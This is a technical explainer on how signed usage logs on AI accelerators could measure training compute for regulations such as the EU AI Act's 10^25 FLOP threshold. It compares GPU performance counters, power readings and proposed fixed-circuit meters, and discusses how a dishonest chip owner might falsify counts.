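# From hardware counters to signed usage logs on AI chips: how the measurement can be trusted

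## What does a signature on a usage log prove?

Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processor (GPU) used in AI data centres. Several AI governance proposals would have each accelerator keep a usage log, a record of how much computing it does, and sign every entry with a cryptographic key. A regulator, or the other side of a treaty, could then check the record remotely. Computing is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

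A valid signature shows which key signed an entry and that nobody has altered the entry since, but not that the number in it was correct when it was signed.

### Why anyone wants the log

The best-known rule tied to an amount of computing is in the European Union's AI Act. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, unless its provider (the company that puts it on the market) persuades the European Commission otherwise. The provider of a model classed as posing systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

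The provider supplies the figure that decides all this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. It must also give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, documentation of the computing on request. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) let the provider choose the estimation method, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30% in the provider's own "best judgement". A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a run that took 1.04 × 10^25.

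One method in the guidelines multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Total computation in FLOP is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the average share of that peak the chips actually reached. In one worked example, a model needed 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU with a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Assuming a U of 50% gives a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A cloud company's billing records show the chip-hours, and the data sheet gives H, but U is an assumption. If U were actually 60%, the total would be a fifth higher, and nobody outside the company could easily tell. A counter on the chip would replace the assumed U with a measured value, which is a major reason for on-chip logging.

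Without such a counter, the checks are coarse. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, worry about two kinds of cheating: reporting too little computing for a run, and not declaring the run at all. Against under-reporting they suggest comparing the provider's hardware-based estimate with a second one based on the model's size and training data. A mismatch of more than tenfold would be evidence of non-compliance. A provider that halved its figure would pass that test comfortably, though the regulator could also work out its own estimate, for instance from energy use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, looked at the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found reliance on self-reported figures in all three, with no independent technical means of checking them. (The American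 reporting rule no longer exists; a later executive order revoked it in January 2025.)

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers over the European figure, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

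Even a perfect log would not give the legal figure by itself. The Commission's guidelines allow providers to leave out computing used to evaluate a model, run experiments whose results they discard, and recompute intermediate values to save memory. A counter includes all of this in its total. Someone would still have to determine which entries belong to which model, and which work within a training run counts toward the legal figure.

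### The first proposals

Shavit (2023) proposed the earliest detailed scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* It was meant to let governments verify compliance with rules on large training runs, at home and in each other's countries. The scheme relies on firmware, the software that runs on small processors inside a device and controls its hardware. At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip, copy the part of the neural network held in its memory, and compute a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string computed from data in such a way that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. The chip would store this hash, rather than a count of FLOP, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the inspecting side trusts. The owner would later have to produce a training history that accounts for the hash. Shavit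 also wanted governments to track chips through the supply chain, because inspectors learn nothing from a log about chips they do not know exist.

In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a more general platform, a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip that could support different governance mechanisms (CNAS, 2024). RAND working paper WR-A3056-1 (2024), by Kulp and colleagues, describes something closer to a meter. According to Ansari's summary, the paper notes that the H100 already has counters for computing and data traffic, and that designers could adapt them for governance and add logic to enforce a maximum set by a licence. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development, and cites one estimate that it would take 18 months to 4 years to build, then another 4 years before enough chips in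 use had it.

### From a count to a signed entry

The measurement path is the series of steps that turns a physical event inside the chip into an entry in a file: count, read, convert, format, sign and export. It begins at a performance counter, a hardware register whose value goes up each time some event happens, such as a clock cycle of activity or an instruction being issued. At the signing step, a component uses a private key, a secret number, to compute a digital signature from the entry's hash. Only a holder of the private key can produce this signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check.

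Take an invented accelerator that started at midnight and writes an entry every ten minutes. By ten past twelve it is on its 73rd.

| Step | What happens | Sample value | Does the signature expose a falsehood introduced here? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count | A counter goes up by one for each matrix instruction | From 5.184 × 10^15 to 5.256 × 10^15 | No |
| Read | Firmware reads the counter at the start and end of the interval and subtracts | 7.2 × 10^13 instructions | No |
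| Convert | Firmware multiplies by 4,096, the number of operations in one instruction | 2.95 × 10^17 FLOP | No |
| Format | Firmware sets out the total with the chip's identity, the time and a serial number | Chip A-0417, 12:00–12:10, entry 73, 2.95 × 10^17 FLOP | No |
| Sign | The signing component hashes the entry and signs the hash | Hash 9f3c…, signature 71be… | The signature comes into being here |
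| Export | Entry and signature leave the chip for storage or for the verifier | The same entry and signature | Yes |

The rate is about half the H100's peak, which is respectable for training work. The verifier, the party that checks the log, hashes the entry again and tests the signature with the public key. The test fails if anyone changed even one digit of the entry after it left the chip, for example by editing 2.95 to 1.95.

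Now suppose that the firmware multiplies by 2,048 because its programmer counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. The entry records 1.47 × 10^17 FLOP, and its signature is valid. Ten thousand such chips would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 23.5 days and produce some 34 million entries. Those entries would add up to half the true amount, even though every signature would pass the verifier's test.

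The signature shows that the entry is authentic, meaning that this key signed it. The entry is accurate only if its number matches what the chip did, which depends on the trusted computing base (TCB), every component whose failure or compromise could make the log false. For the sample entry, the TCB includes the counter circuit, the firmware that reads, converts and formats the count, the component that holds the key, and the connections between them.

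What a signature proves depends heavily on where along the path the entry is signed. The accelerator sits in a host, a server that the chip's owner controls, including its operating system and drivers. If the chip signs the entry before the host touches it, the host can lose or delay the entry but cannot rewrite it. If software on the host reads the counter and passes a total back to the chip for signing, the host is part of the TCB, and the chip signs whatever total the owner's software supplies. Signing earlier shrinks the TCB. If the chip signed the raw count of 7.2 × 10^13, the verifier would do the multiplication, so the error over 2,048 could not arise inside the chip. The verifier would still have to trust the count and the way it was read.

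Chip designers have standard ways of controlling which firmware runs. They start from a root of trust, the hardware and first code on which all of a device's later security checks depend. Secure boot then runs each piece of firmware only if its signature is valid. The device can then issue an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the firmware it loaded. The statement contains a hash of the firmware, called a firmware measurement, which is unrelated to the measurement of usage. The verifier compares this hash with a reference value.

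These mechanisms would help a verifier find the constant 2,048 and object to it, provided the verifier has the firmware's source code and can confirm that it produces the attested hash. But an attestation identifies the firmware without showing that it is correct. The firmware hash also doesn't cover the counter, because the counter is a circuit.

### The owner as adversary

Secure boot on a laptop protects the owner from thieves and malicious software, so the owner wants it to work, whereas the owner of an accelerator may benefit from a log that understates use. That owner also has physical possession of the chip, controls the host and chooses what to run. In Shavit's terms, the owner is the prover, who must show compliance to a verifier and may be lying. He models the prover as a "covert adversary", one who will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. A company that depends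 on its licence fits that description fairly well, as does a government that wants its rivals to keep to a treaty. A covert adversary is a weaker opponent than one who does not care about being caught, and a good chance of detecting its cheating is nearly as useful as preventing it.

The prover controls much of the machine. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), which deals with estimating computing from electricity use, assumes that the operator controls the workload, the values and numeric formats it uses, the clocks and the idle states. But it also assumes that the verifier has a trusted meter outside the chip, whose readings nobody can forge. With an on-chip log, the meter is inside hardware the prover owns, and the question is whether it can be trusted.

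Existing protections do not settle the dispute. Confidential computing comes closest because it is also meant for people who may not trust a machine's owner, such as a cloud company's customers. It uses hardware to shield running code and data from that owner. But Ansari notes that such systems generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, and quotes the RAND paper's finding that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

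Ansari distinguishes three tiers of owner by how far they might go. Commercial actors, who want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties, mostly attack logic. They change firmware where secure boot is weak, reshape workloads so that classifiers mislabel them, or exploit bugs in the code that checks licences. Ansari thinks properly enforced secure boot and signed firmware can in principle deal with them. Well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions can add selective physical attacks. They might recover a key by analysing a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or disturb its voltage at the right instant to corrupt a counter. Nation states have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wires and edit its circuits with an ion beam.

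The distinction between commercial and non-state actors seems weak. Ansari says the tools for power analysis are commercially available, and a company that can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP can afford them. Fear of being caught may restrain such a company more than lack of means does.

Attacks differ in how many chips they can affect at least as much as in the skill they require. Ansari points out that editing circuits chip by chip is infeasible across thousands of accelerators. One flaw in the logging firmware, however, could falsify every entry from every chip that runs it. A backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging can also affect many chips, so Ansari regards this kind of supply-chain compromise as a more serious threat from states than editing individual chips.

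Ansari argues for tamper-evident hardware to counter attacks on individual chips. Such hardware is built so that interference leaves signs an inspector can find, even if it cannot always prevent the interference. CNAS likewise suggested tamper-evidence as a feasible next step where occasional physical inspections are possible. Shavit had calculated that, for an owner with 100,000 chips, inspecting 771 a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that used twice a limit of about 10^25 FLOP, provided each chip took a snapshot every ten days on average. The calculation relies on inspectors being able to recognise a tampered chip. If every chip left the factory with a backdoor, they would have no untouched chip for comparison.

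The chipmaker and the logging device may be suspect as well as the owner. Shavit suggests that a chipmaker and a prover could collude on firmware that can switch the logging off. The prover may also fear that a logging device will leak its secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring equipment designed so that the two sides don't have to trust the same processor.

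The signature scheme might break, and Ansari warns that cryptography built into hardware can be impossible to replace without replacing the hardware. The clock might be wrong, so that entry 73 covers twenty minutes of work instead of ten. Stored entries might disappear. From here on, we assume that none of this happens and ask only whether the figure of 2.95 × 10^17 was true when the chip signed it.

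## What do accelerator counters measure, and how accurately?

The invented accelerator in the worked example had a counter that went up by one for every matrix instruction. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are measured less directly. The company's monitoring software for large clusters, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), mainly shows the fraction of time each part of a chip was busy. Converting that fraction into FLOP requires several assumptions. If nobody cheats, the result can be within a few percent of the true figure, but one wrong assumption can double or halve it.

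### What the counters record

An H100 contains 132 processors called streaming multiprocessors. Each has ordinary arithmetic units and also tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of two matrices in a single instruction. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) reports that one multiprocessor can perform 4,096 FLOP per clock cycle on its tensor cores in 16-bit number formats, against 256 on its ordinary units in a 32-bit format. Matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the FLOP in a layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. A meter for AI work therefore mostly needs to measure tensor core activity.

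Nvidia's *Profiling*, part of the DCGM documentation, defines the activity and traffic metrics in this table. Clock, energy and power readings come from other sensors on the same chip or board.

| Signal | What it records | Exact, averaged or sampled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiprocessor activity | Share of time a multiprocessor had at least one group of threads on it | Average over the interval |
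| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the tensor cores were active | Average, from cycle counts covering the whole interval |
| FP64, FP32 and FP16 activity | Share of cycles in which the ordinary unit for each number format was active | Average over the interval |
| Memory activity | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's memory | Average over the interval |
| NVLink and PCIe traffic | Bytes per second to other chips and to the host | Average over the interval |
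| Clock frequency | Speed of the multiprocessors | A single instantaneous reading |
| Energy | Millijoules used so far | Running total |
| Power | Watts | Average over a window that varies by model and driver |

Multiprocessor activity includes threads that are waiting for data from memory, so a multiprocessor can count as active without computing. Tensor activity is a better guide to computation, although a value of 20% could mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors ran at full capacity or that all of them ran a fifth of the time. This ambiguity doesn't matter for a usage log, because the total is the same.

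DCGM updates these averages once a second by default and every 100 milliseconds at the fastest. The hardware counts every active cycle and every elapsed cycle in the window, and the tensor figure is the first count divided by the second, so it includes short bursts. The figure does not show which program was running.

Engineers can also get exact instruction counts, but usually from a developer's profiler, which slows the program down. Pedersen and colleagues calculated the FLOP for one family of Nvidia's matrix routines in advance and compared them with the profiler's count. The two agreed to within 1,000 FLOP in every test, a negligible difference given that multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP.

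### How a programmable monitor works

A chip can detect many more kinds of event than it has registers to count them. According to *SoK*, a study of performance counters in security research (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019), an Intel processor core typically has three counters for fixed events and four programmable ones, but there are hundreds of possible events. Software with operating-system privileges chooses an event by writing the event's code into a control register. The counter then goes up each time the event occurs. Other software can read the counter at any time, or the chip can interrupt the program after a set number of events so that the system can take a reading.

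A counter has a fixed width, so it eventually overflows and restarts from zero. If the invented accelerator's counter were 48 bits wide, it would overflow about every 39 minutes at the rate in the worked example. Firmware that reads it every ten minutes can detect the drop and correct for it. Firmware that stalled for an hour could miss 2.8 × 10^14 instructions with no sign of the error, and a reset between two readings would look much the same as an overflow unless something recorded it.

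When someone requests more events than the registers can hold, the monitor alternates between them. It might count one event for a quarter of the time and multiply the result by four, which is accurate only if the uncounted periods resemble the counted one. GPUs also have this limit. On Nvidia's T4, DCGM can collect tensor activity and FP32 activity together, but has to alternate between those and FP64 or FP16 activity. If the user requests readings too often while it alternates, some come back as zero.

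*Performance Counters*, an older Nvidia document, describes one collection mechanism that, for many types of unit, can reach only some of the units on a chip at once. Covering them all requires running the same program several times, which risks assigning work to the wrong pass. A developer can rerun a short routine, but a month-long training run happens only once, so a logger would have to stick to events that fit into the registers together.

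Access to DCGM's profiling counters requires administrator rights, which a company has on its own servers. Collection also conflicts with Nvidia's developer tools, so the administrator can pause it, which leaves the metrics blank for every GPU under that copy of the monitoring service. Such pauses are ordinary during debugging, so a log built on these counters would contain innocent gaps. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) also warns that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters.

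### From activity to FLOP

The European Commission's formula needs a value for U, the share of peak speed that the chips actually reached. Pedersen and colleagues estimate it from two signals:

U = A × f / f_max

Here A is tensor activity, f is the actual clock frequency, and f_max is the highest frequency at which the tensor cores run. A chip running at a lower frequency has fewer cycles per second, so it does less work at the same level of activity.

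The peak, H, follows from the design of the chip. An H100 has 132 multiprocessors, each performing 4,096 FLOP per cycle in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, at up to 1,830 million cycles a second. Multiplied together, these give 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. If the tensor cores are active half the time at full clock speed, one GPU performs

0.5 × 989 × 10^12 × 86,400 ≈ 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP a day.

Reaching 10^25 FLOP then takes about 234,000 GPU-days. The next table keeps tensor activity at 50% and changes one assumption at a time.

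| Assumption | FLOP per GPU per day | GPU-days to reach 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 at full clock speed | 4.3 × 10^19 | 234,000 |
| BF16 with the clock at 1,352 MHz | 3.2 × 10^19 | 317,000 |
| TF32, a more precise format | 2.1 × 10^19 | 468,000 |
| FP8, an 8-bit format | 8.5 × 10^19 | 117,000 |
| BF16 using sparsity, with skipped operations counted | 8.5 × 10^19 | 117,000 |

The slower clock is realistic. During a long BF16 multiplication on an H100, Pedersen and colleagues saw the frequency vary between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz, with a mean of 1,352 MHz, as the chip managed its power and heat. A logger that recorded activity but ignored the clock would have overstated the work by 35%. Choosing the wrong f_max would cause a smaller error. Other parts of the multiprocessor can run at 1,980 MHz, and using that number would shift the answer by 8%.

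Number format is a bigger problem. Tensor cores perform twice as many operations per cycle in FP8 as in BF16, but the activity counter doesn't distinguish between them. Many training runs mix formats. If half the operations were in BF16 and half in FP8, the effective peak would be about 1,319 × 10^12 FLOP/s, but calculating this requires knowing the split, which tensor activity doesn't show. According to Nvidia, the metric also covers integer matrix instructions, which aren't floating-point operations.

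Nvidia's tensor cores can exploit sparsity by skipping half the multiplications when two of every four weights in a matrix are zero, and the company's data sheets quote a doubled peak for this mode. Someone has to decide whether a skipped multiplication counts as an operation, because the fraction of active cycles doesn't determine this.

Counting instructions instead of cycles would remove the clock from the calculation, but the number of operations per instruction would still matter. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of neural networks on small devices, counts each addition or multiplication as one FLOP and each fused multiply-add as two, and applies a factor of 2,048 to tensor instructions on Nvidia's Ampere generation. On the older Volta generation, one tensor instruction performs 8,192 FLOP. An earlier draft of *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026), a paper on numerical methods for GPUs, made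 the same mistake in places as the invented programmer, counting a multiplication and an addition as one operation, and independent reviewers caught it.

### How accurate the GPU counters are

To test their estimate under controlled conditions, Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes in each of seven combinations of GPU and number format, for five minutes each. On H100s in a 16-bit format, the counters differed from the true utilisation by 1.9 percentage points on average. Most of this error came from padding. Matrix software cuts its work into tiles of fixed size and fills the incomplete ones with zeros, which the hardware also multiplies. Padding usually added 2–5% to the FLOP for large matrices, and could add more than 50% for very small ones. Correcting for padding reduced the average error to 0.06 points. Reading the clock only every 30 seconds added at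 most 0.22 points of error over 50 minutes.

The results were less consistent for real training jobs. For 608 jobs on H100s, the team compared the counters with utilisation figures that training software had calculated from each model's design. The averages were almost identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%, but the two figures for each job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and their correlation was only 0.53. The correlation rose to 0.78, the figure in the study's abstract, after the team excluded 82 jobs in which the software had miscounted.

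For one of those jobs, the software reported 54% utilisation when the counters showed 26%, because it had assumed that parts of the model were larger than they were. The study concludes that large gaps consistently came from the software and not from the counters, but its own results leave some room for doubt. Correcting the software brought that job's figure down to 18%, which leaves the counter figure more than a third higher, and 48 jobs on 16 GPUs showed an average gap of 12 points that the study does not explain. Agreement was much better on large jobs, which are the ones a regulator would care about. The average gap was under five points in every group of jobs that used 768 GPUs or more.

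The software and counter figures can differ even when both are right. In a run that trained a video model on 256 GPUs, the software calculated 26% and the counters measured 34%. To save memory, the chips had computed some intermediate values a second time, and including this repeated work raised the software's figure to 33%. The Commission lets providers leave this work out, so the lower figure would be closer to the legal one, and a perfectly accurate counter would exceed it by about 30%.

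### Power readings

A usage log might also record power, where errors are larger even without tampering. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs with a program that switched repeatedly between heavy work and idling. Where they had physical access, they compared readings from nvidia-smi, Nvidia's standard command-line tool, with an external meter. On the A100, the H100's predecessor, the tool averaged power over only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, so the same short program appeared to draw anything from 80 to 200 watts. The H100 behaved this way in its "instant" mode, while its default reading was an average over one second.

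On the A100, the standard deviation of the energy error reached 30% for a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds. Adding pauses so that the sensor sampled different parts of the cycle reduced it to below 5%. Yang and colleagues also found a typical error of about ±5% of the reading, whereas Nvidia's documentation specified ±5 watts. On a 700-watt GPU, 5% is 35 watts. On some models, a driver update changed the averaging window from one second to a tenth of a second, and a later update changed it back, so the same log field could have covered different averaging windows in different months.

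Running totals avoid much of this. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses Nvidia's cumulative energy counter because one-second power averages blur the short phases of generating text. AMD's GPUs have a similar counter, which updates every millisecond. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) calculates power on AMD's MI250X by dividing the difference between successive readings by the time between them. The result followed changes in load within milliseconds, whereas AMD's own averaged power figure took a few seconds to catch up. On the Frontier supercomputer, the on-chip figures were still about 9% below those from sensors elsewhere on the board. The board sensors measure power before a voltage conversion that wastes some of it, so an engineer would expect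 a gap of roughly this size.

### When counters serve as evidence

Security researchers have long used counters on ordinary processors, often to detect malicious software. Das and colleagues reviewed 41 papers that used counters this way and found that only four acknowledged that counts can vary between identical runs, and none corrected for it. They also ran small programs, whose instruction counts they could work out by hand, on three generations of Intel processor. Most errors were tiny. For a loop of 2,000,007 instructions, the counter registered 2,000,253. The excess matched the number of times the operating system had to supply memory. But for a program of 1,000,007 instructions that used a special prefix to repeat one instruction a million times, the counter registered only 254. It apparently counted all the repetitions as a single instruction.

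These results do not carry over directly to tensor cores, but they suggest that anyone designing a meter should test it on programs whose correct counts are known, including unusual ones, before trusting that an event counts what its name says. Das and colleagues also found that counts leak between programs that share a processor unless the system saves them each time it switches programs. In one minute-long test, this could have corrupted about 15% of the readings. Such leaks would not affect a log of a chip's total work, but a log that divides the total between models could be wrong.

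Pott, Wilke and colleagues (2026), in *HPCCFA*, tried to use the counters to check that a protected program had followed a permitted sequence of steps. They used only events whose counts are the same on every run. A small trusted program had sole control of the counters and read them whenever the protected program handed over control. The verifier then checked whether any permitted path, with its loops repeated any number of times, could have produced those totals.

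This worked on short stretches of code but failed on long ones, because loops can produce many different totals. With a single counter, for example, a program with one loop of three instructions and another of five can add any number from eight upwards to its total, so almost no total looks suspicious. In a small cryptographic program, the method caught about three-quarters of the altered stretches, but close to none when the researchers weighted each stretch by its length. Simulating 17 counters instead of the three on their board helped only a little. Reading the counters at many more points raised detection to almost 100%, but made the program take 14 times as long.

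A usage log that needs only a total can be built from far fewer readings. However, a great many different programs could produce the same ten-minute count, even if that count is exact.

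## Should the meter be a fixed circuit or a reused performance monitor?

When nobody cheats, existing GPU counters can come within a few percent of the true figure. But their makers built them to help engineers tune programs, and privileged software can change what they count. For a new chip, the better choice is probably a fixed circuit that only counts, with the count interpreted elsewhere, though nobody has built one. Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. A log on today's chips would have to reuse their existing counters.

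### Three designs

Ansari distinguishes three ways to build a meter into an accelerator. The first spreads thousands of small "security blocks" over the die, the piece of silicon that carries the chip's circuits. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) works out this design. The second adds a separate "guarantee processor" inside a sealed enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes it, and its companion report, *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers the engineering. The third and cheapest reuses the chip's performance counters, as the RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues suggested in 2024.

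| | Security blocks | Guarantee processor | Reused counters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it counts | Operations that pass through each block | FLOP on its own accelerator, plus the FLOP behind data from other accelerators | Events such as active cycles, instructions and bytes |
| Who can change the count | A licence raises it, each operation lowers it, and a restart clears it | The processor's own code, which changes only if enough parties sign the update | Firmware and privileged software |
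| What the verifier must trust | The layout of the blocks and the holder of the licence keys | The processor, its code, the enclosure and the source of the FLOP figure | The counters, their settings, and all firmware and software that handles the readings |
| Stated cost | Under 40,000 transistors per block; 10,000 blocks take about 0.5% of an H100 | $10–100 million for an outside development effort | The lowest of the three, according to Ansari |
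| Readiness | A design on paper, which needs new chips | A prototype that measures power; 2–4 years to deployment if integration is easy | The counters exist, but protected logging does not |

Petrie designed the security blocks to license computing as well as record it. Each block performs a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works only while its usage allowance is above zero. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on, and once it has been topped up, each operation the block lets through lowers it by one. To top it up, the owner takes a nonce, a random number generated by the block and used only once, to a licensing authority, which signs a licence for it. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into its circuits and raises the allowance if the signature is valid.

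Most of the block's area is used to check signatures. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks 40,000 is barely enough, because defences against power analysis and voltage glitches have taken up extra area in smartcards. Even blocks three times the size would use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors, so the extra area looks acceptable.

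Turning these blocks into a meter would take more than adding a log. Resetting an allowance to zero at every restart only forces the owner to get a new licence, but resetting a usage total could let the owner erase evidence. Each block also counts only its own kind of operation, so someone would have to work out how thousands of these counts relate to FLOP. Petrie's main design stores no secrets on the chip, because checking a licence takes only a public key. A block that signed log entries would need a private key, which an attacker could try to extract. Petrie suggests, as future work, that the blocks could produce a shared audit log.

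The guarantee processor may not measure anything itself. Petrie and Aarne assume it has a running FLOP total for its accelerator, which could come from performance counters, from scanning the programs the chip runs, or from estimates based on power use. If the total comes from performance counters, its accuracy depends on the accelerator's circuits and firmware.

The design's main contribution is a way to measure how much computing went into a particular model, which a counter on one chip cannot do. Each guarantee processor starts a session with a new identifier and a count of zero. Whenever its accelerator sends data to another, the processor attaches a list of every session that could have influenced the data, with the FLOP count for each. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own list and keeps the higher count for any session already there.

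The list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed on only a single total, A would add B's figure of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a list, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct 3,000. Petrie and Aarne calculate that the list for a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes. An owner could still evade the count by bringing in the results of an earlier, undeclared run as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for outside data, or that the system could delay its use by months.

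This only works if the guarantee processor can monitor all the data going in and out. Ansari writes that the published literature has not yet addressed how much this would slow the chip down. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate one part of the overhead, which is encryption. Encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic to other chips would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11%. They did not measure either figure, and they note that dedicated circuits might be more efficient.

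Ansari considers reused counters the weakest design against a hostile owner, because they were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) write in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a regulator could rely on Nvidia's routine readings from an owner's machine only if the hardware guaranteed that the owner could not switch off or alter them, and could not feed the regulator invented ones. Software alone cannot enforce either condition.

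The range of usable counters is also limited. Rahman and Tajdari report that an earlier monitoring method, which collected detailed counts with one of Nvidia's developer tools, made programs take 13 to 54 times as long. A production meter would have to use signals with less overhead, such as tensor activity. AMD also describes validation of all the counters listed in *MI300 and MI200 Series performance counters and metrics* as preliminary and still in progress, and marks some as needing further evaluation. That is good enough for an engineer looking for a bottleneck, but a regulator deciding whether a company has crossed a legal threshold would want more thorough validation.

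### How a fixed counter would work

The invented accelerator from the worked example, which performs 4,096 operations per matrix instruction, can show what a fixed counter would involve.

The counter needs to connect to the arithmetic units, and a good place to connect it is the signal that marks a matrix instruction as finished, because the chip can't use the result without that signal. Petrie recommends placing security circuits right beside the logic they control, so that anyone who tries to cut one risks damaging the other. The same placement would suit a counter.

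The meter should also cover the ordinary arithmetic units. In a 32-bit format, an H100's ordinary units perform a sixteenth as many operations per cycle as its tensor cores do in 16-bit formats. A meter connected only to the tensor cores would let an owner do unlogged work at that lower rate, which an owner with enough chips might accept.

Finished instructions are a sensible thing to count because their number should be the same every time a program runs. Pott and colleagues contrast them with events such as cache misses (failures to find data in fast memory close to the processor), which can vary between runs. But Weaver, Terpstra and Moore found in *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations* (2013) that on ordinary x86 processors the count of finished instructions also varied between runs and was too high, even in strictly controlled conditions.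 The designers of a fixed counter would have to find such errors before the chip is manufactured.

Next, the circuit converts each instruction into an operation count. For example, multiplying a 16 × 8 block of numbers by an 8 × 16 block takes 2,048 multiplications and 2,048 additions, or 4,096 operations. A small table built into the circuit would hold the count for each combination of instruction and number format.

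The designer then has to decide whether an 8-bit operation should count as much as a 16-bit one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* counts operations in every format equally, including 8-bit integer operations. A regulator might prefer to give smaller formats less weight. The designer doesn't have to choose a weighting if the counter has a separate register for each format.

The circuit adds each result to the register and cannot subtract, so every reading must be at least as high as the one before. The verifier can check this from the signed entries alone. Ordinary performance monitors let software clear a register before timing a program, or load a starting value so that the register overflows after a chosen number of events. A usage log needs neither, because the verifier can subtract one reading from the next. The designer can therefore leave out the circuitry for software writes,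 so that even an attacker with full control of the firmware has no command that lowers the count. Factory test equipment could still change the count, since it can usually load values into a chip's registers to look for defects. The designer would have to keep the counter out of reach of that equipment, or permanently disable the test connection before sale.

A register also loses its contents when the power goes off. An owner could cut the power just before each entry was due and each time keep up to ten minutes of work out of the log, or about 6 × 10^17 operations at 10^15 a second. One remedy is to number the restarts with antifuses, tiny connections that a chip can make once and never undo, so that the log shows how often the chip has restarted. Petrie considers antifuses for a similar purpose and estimates that 2,000 would be enough for one use a day over five years, but warns that setting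 one needs a high-voltage source, which an attacker might disable.

The register must also be wide enough not to overflow. At 10^15 operations a second, slightly more than an H100's peak in BF16, a 64-bit register that counts single operations lasts

2^64 / 10^15 ≈ 18,400 seconds,

or about five hours.

| Width of register | Time until it overflows at 10^15 operations per second |
| --- | --- |
| 48 bits | 0.28 seconds |
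| 64 bits | 5.1 hours |
| 80 bits | 38 years |
| 96 bits | 2.5 million years |

A 64-bit counter can overflow, so a lower reading could mean either an overflow or tampering. An 80-bit counter will not overflow during the chip's working life, so any fall within a session is a reason to investigate. But on a chip ten times as fast, 80 bits would last less than four years. Petrie and Aarne's scheme allows 96 bits for each count, which leaves plenty of room for faster chips.

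Finally, the count has to reach the component that signs it. The safest route is a read-only connection on the same die, because any other firmware that carries the count becomes part of the trusted computing base. A processor that handles 64 bits at a time needs two steps to read an 80-bit count. If the lower part overflows between those steps, the result could be off by 2^64, which is equivalent to five hours of work. To prevent this, the circuit should copy the whole count into a holding register at one instant, and the signer should read that copy.

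### What each approach gets wrong

A fixed counter leaves the verifier with less to trust. The verifier has to know that the circuit is correct and that every chip contains it. Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging a random sample of chips to look for unauthorised changes. That is expensive, but the circuit has no settings that could differ between chips or change from one day to the next.

A verifier can't interpret a programmable monitor's count without knowing which event the monitor was set to count. Someone could set it to count 64-bit matrix instructions, which AI training hardly uses, and the register would correctly show a number close to zero. To rule this out, the log would need a signed record of every setting and every change, and the verifier would have to trust the firmware that produced the record. *BARE-AI* (2026), a design for detecting attacks that flip bits in AI hardware,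 includes configuration hardware that selects different counters for different workloads. This is useful when the signs of an attack depend on the workload, but a log of total FLOP would gain little from it and would have one more setting to protect.

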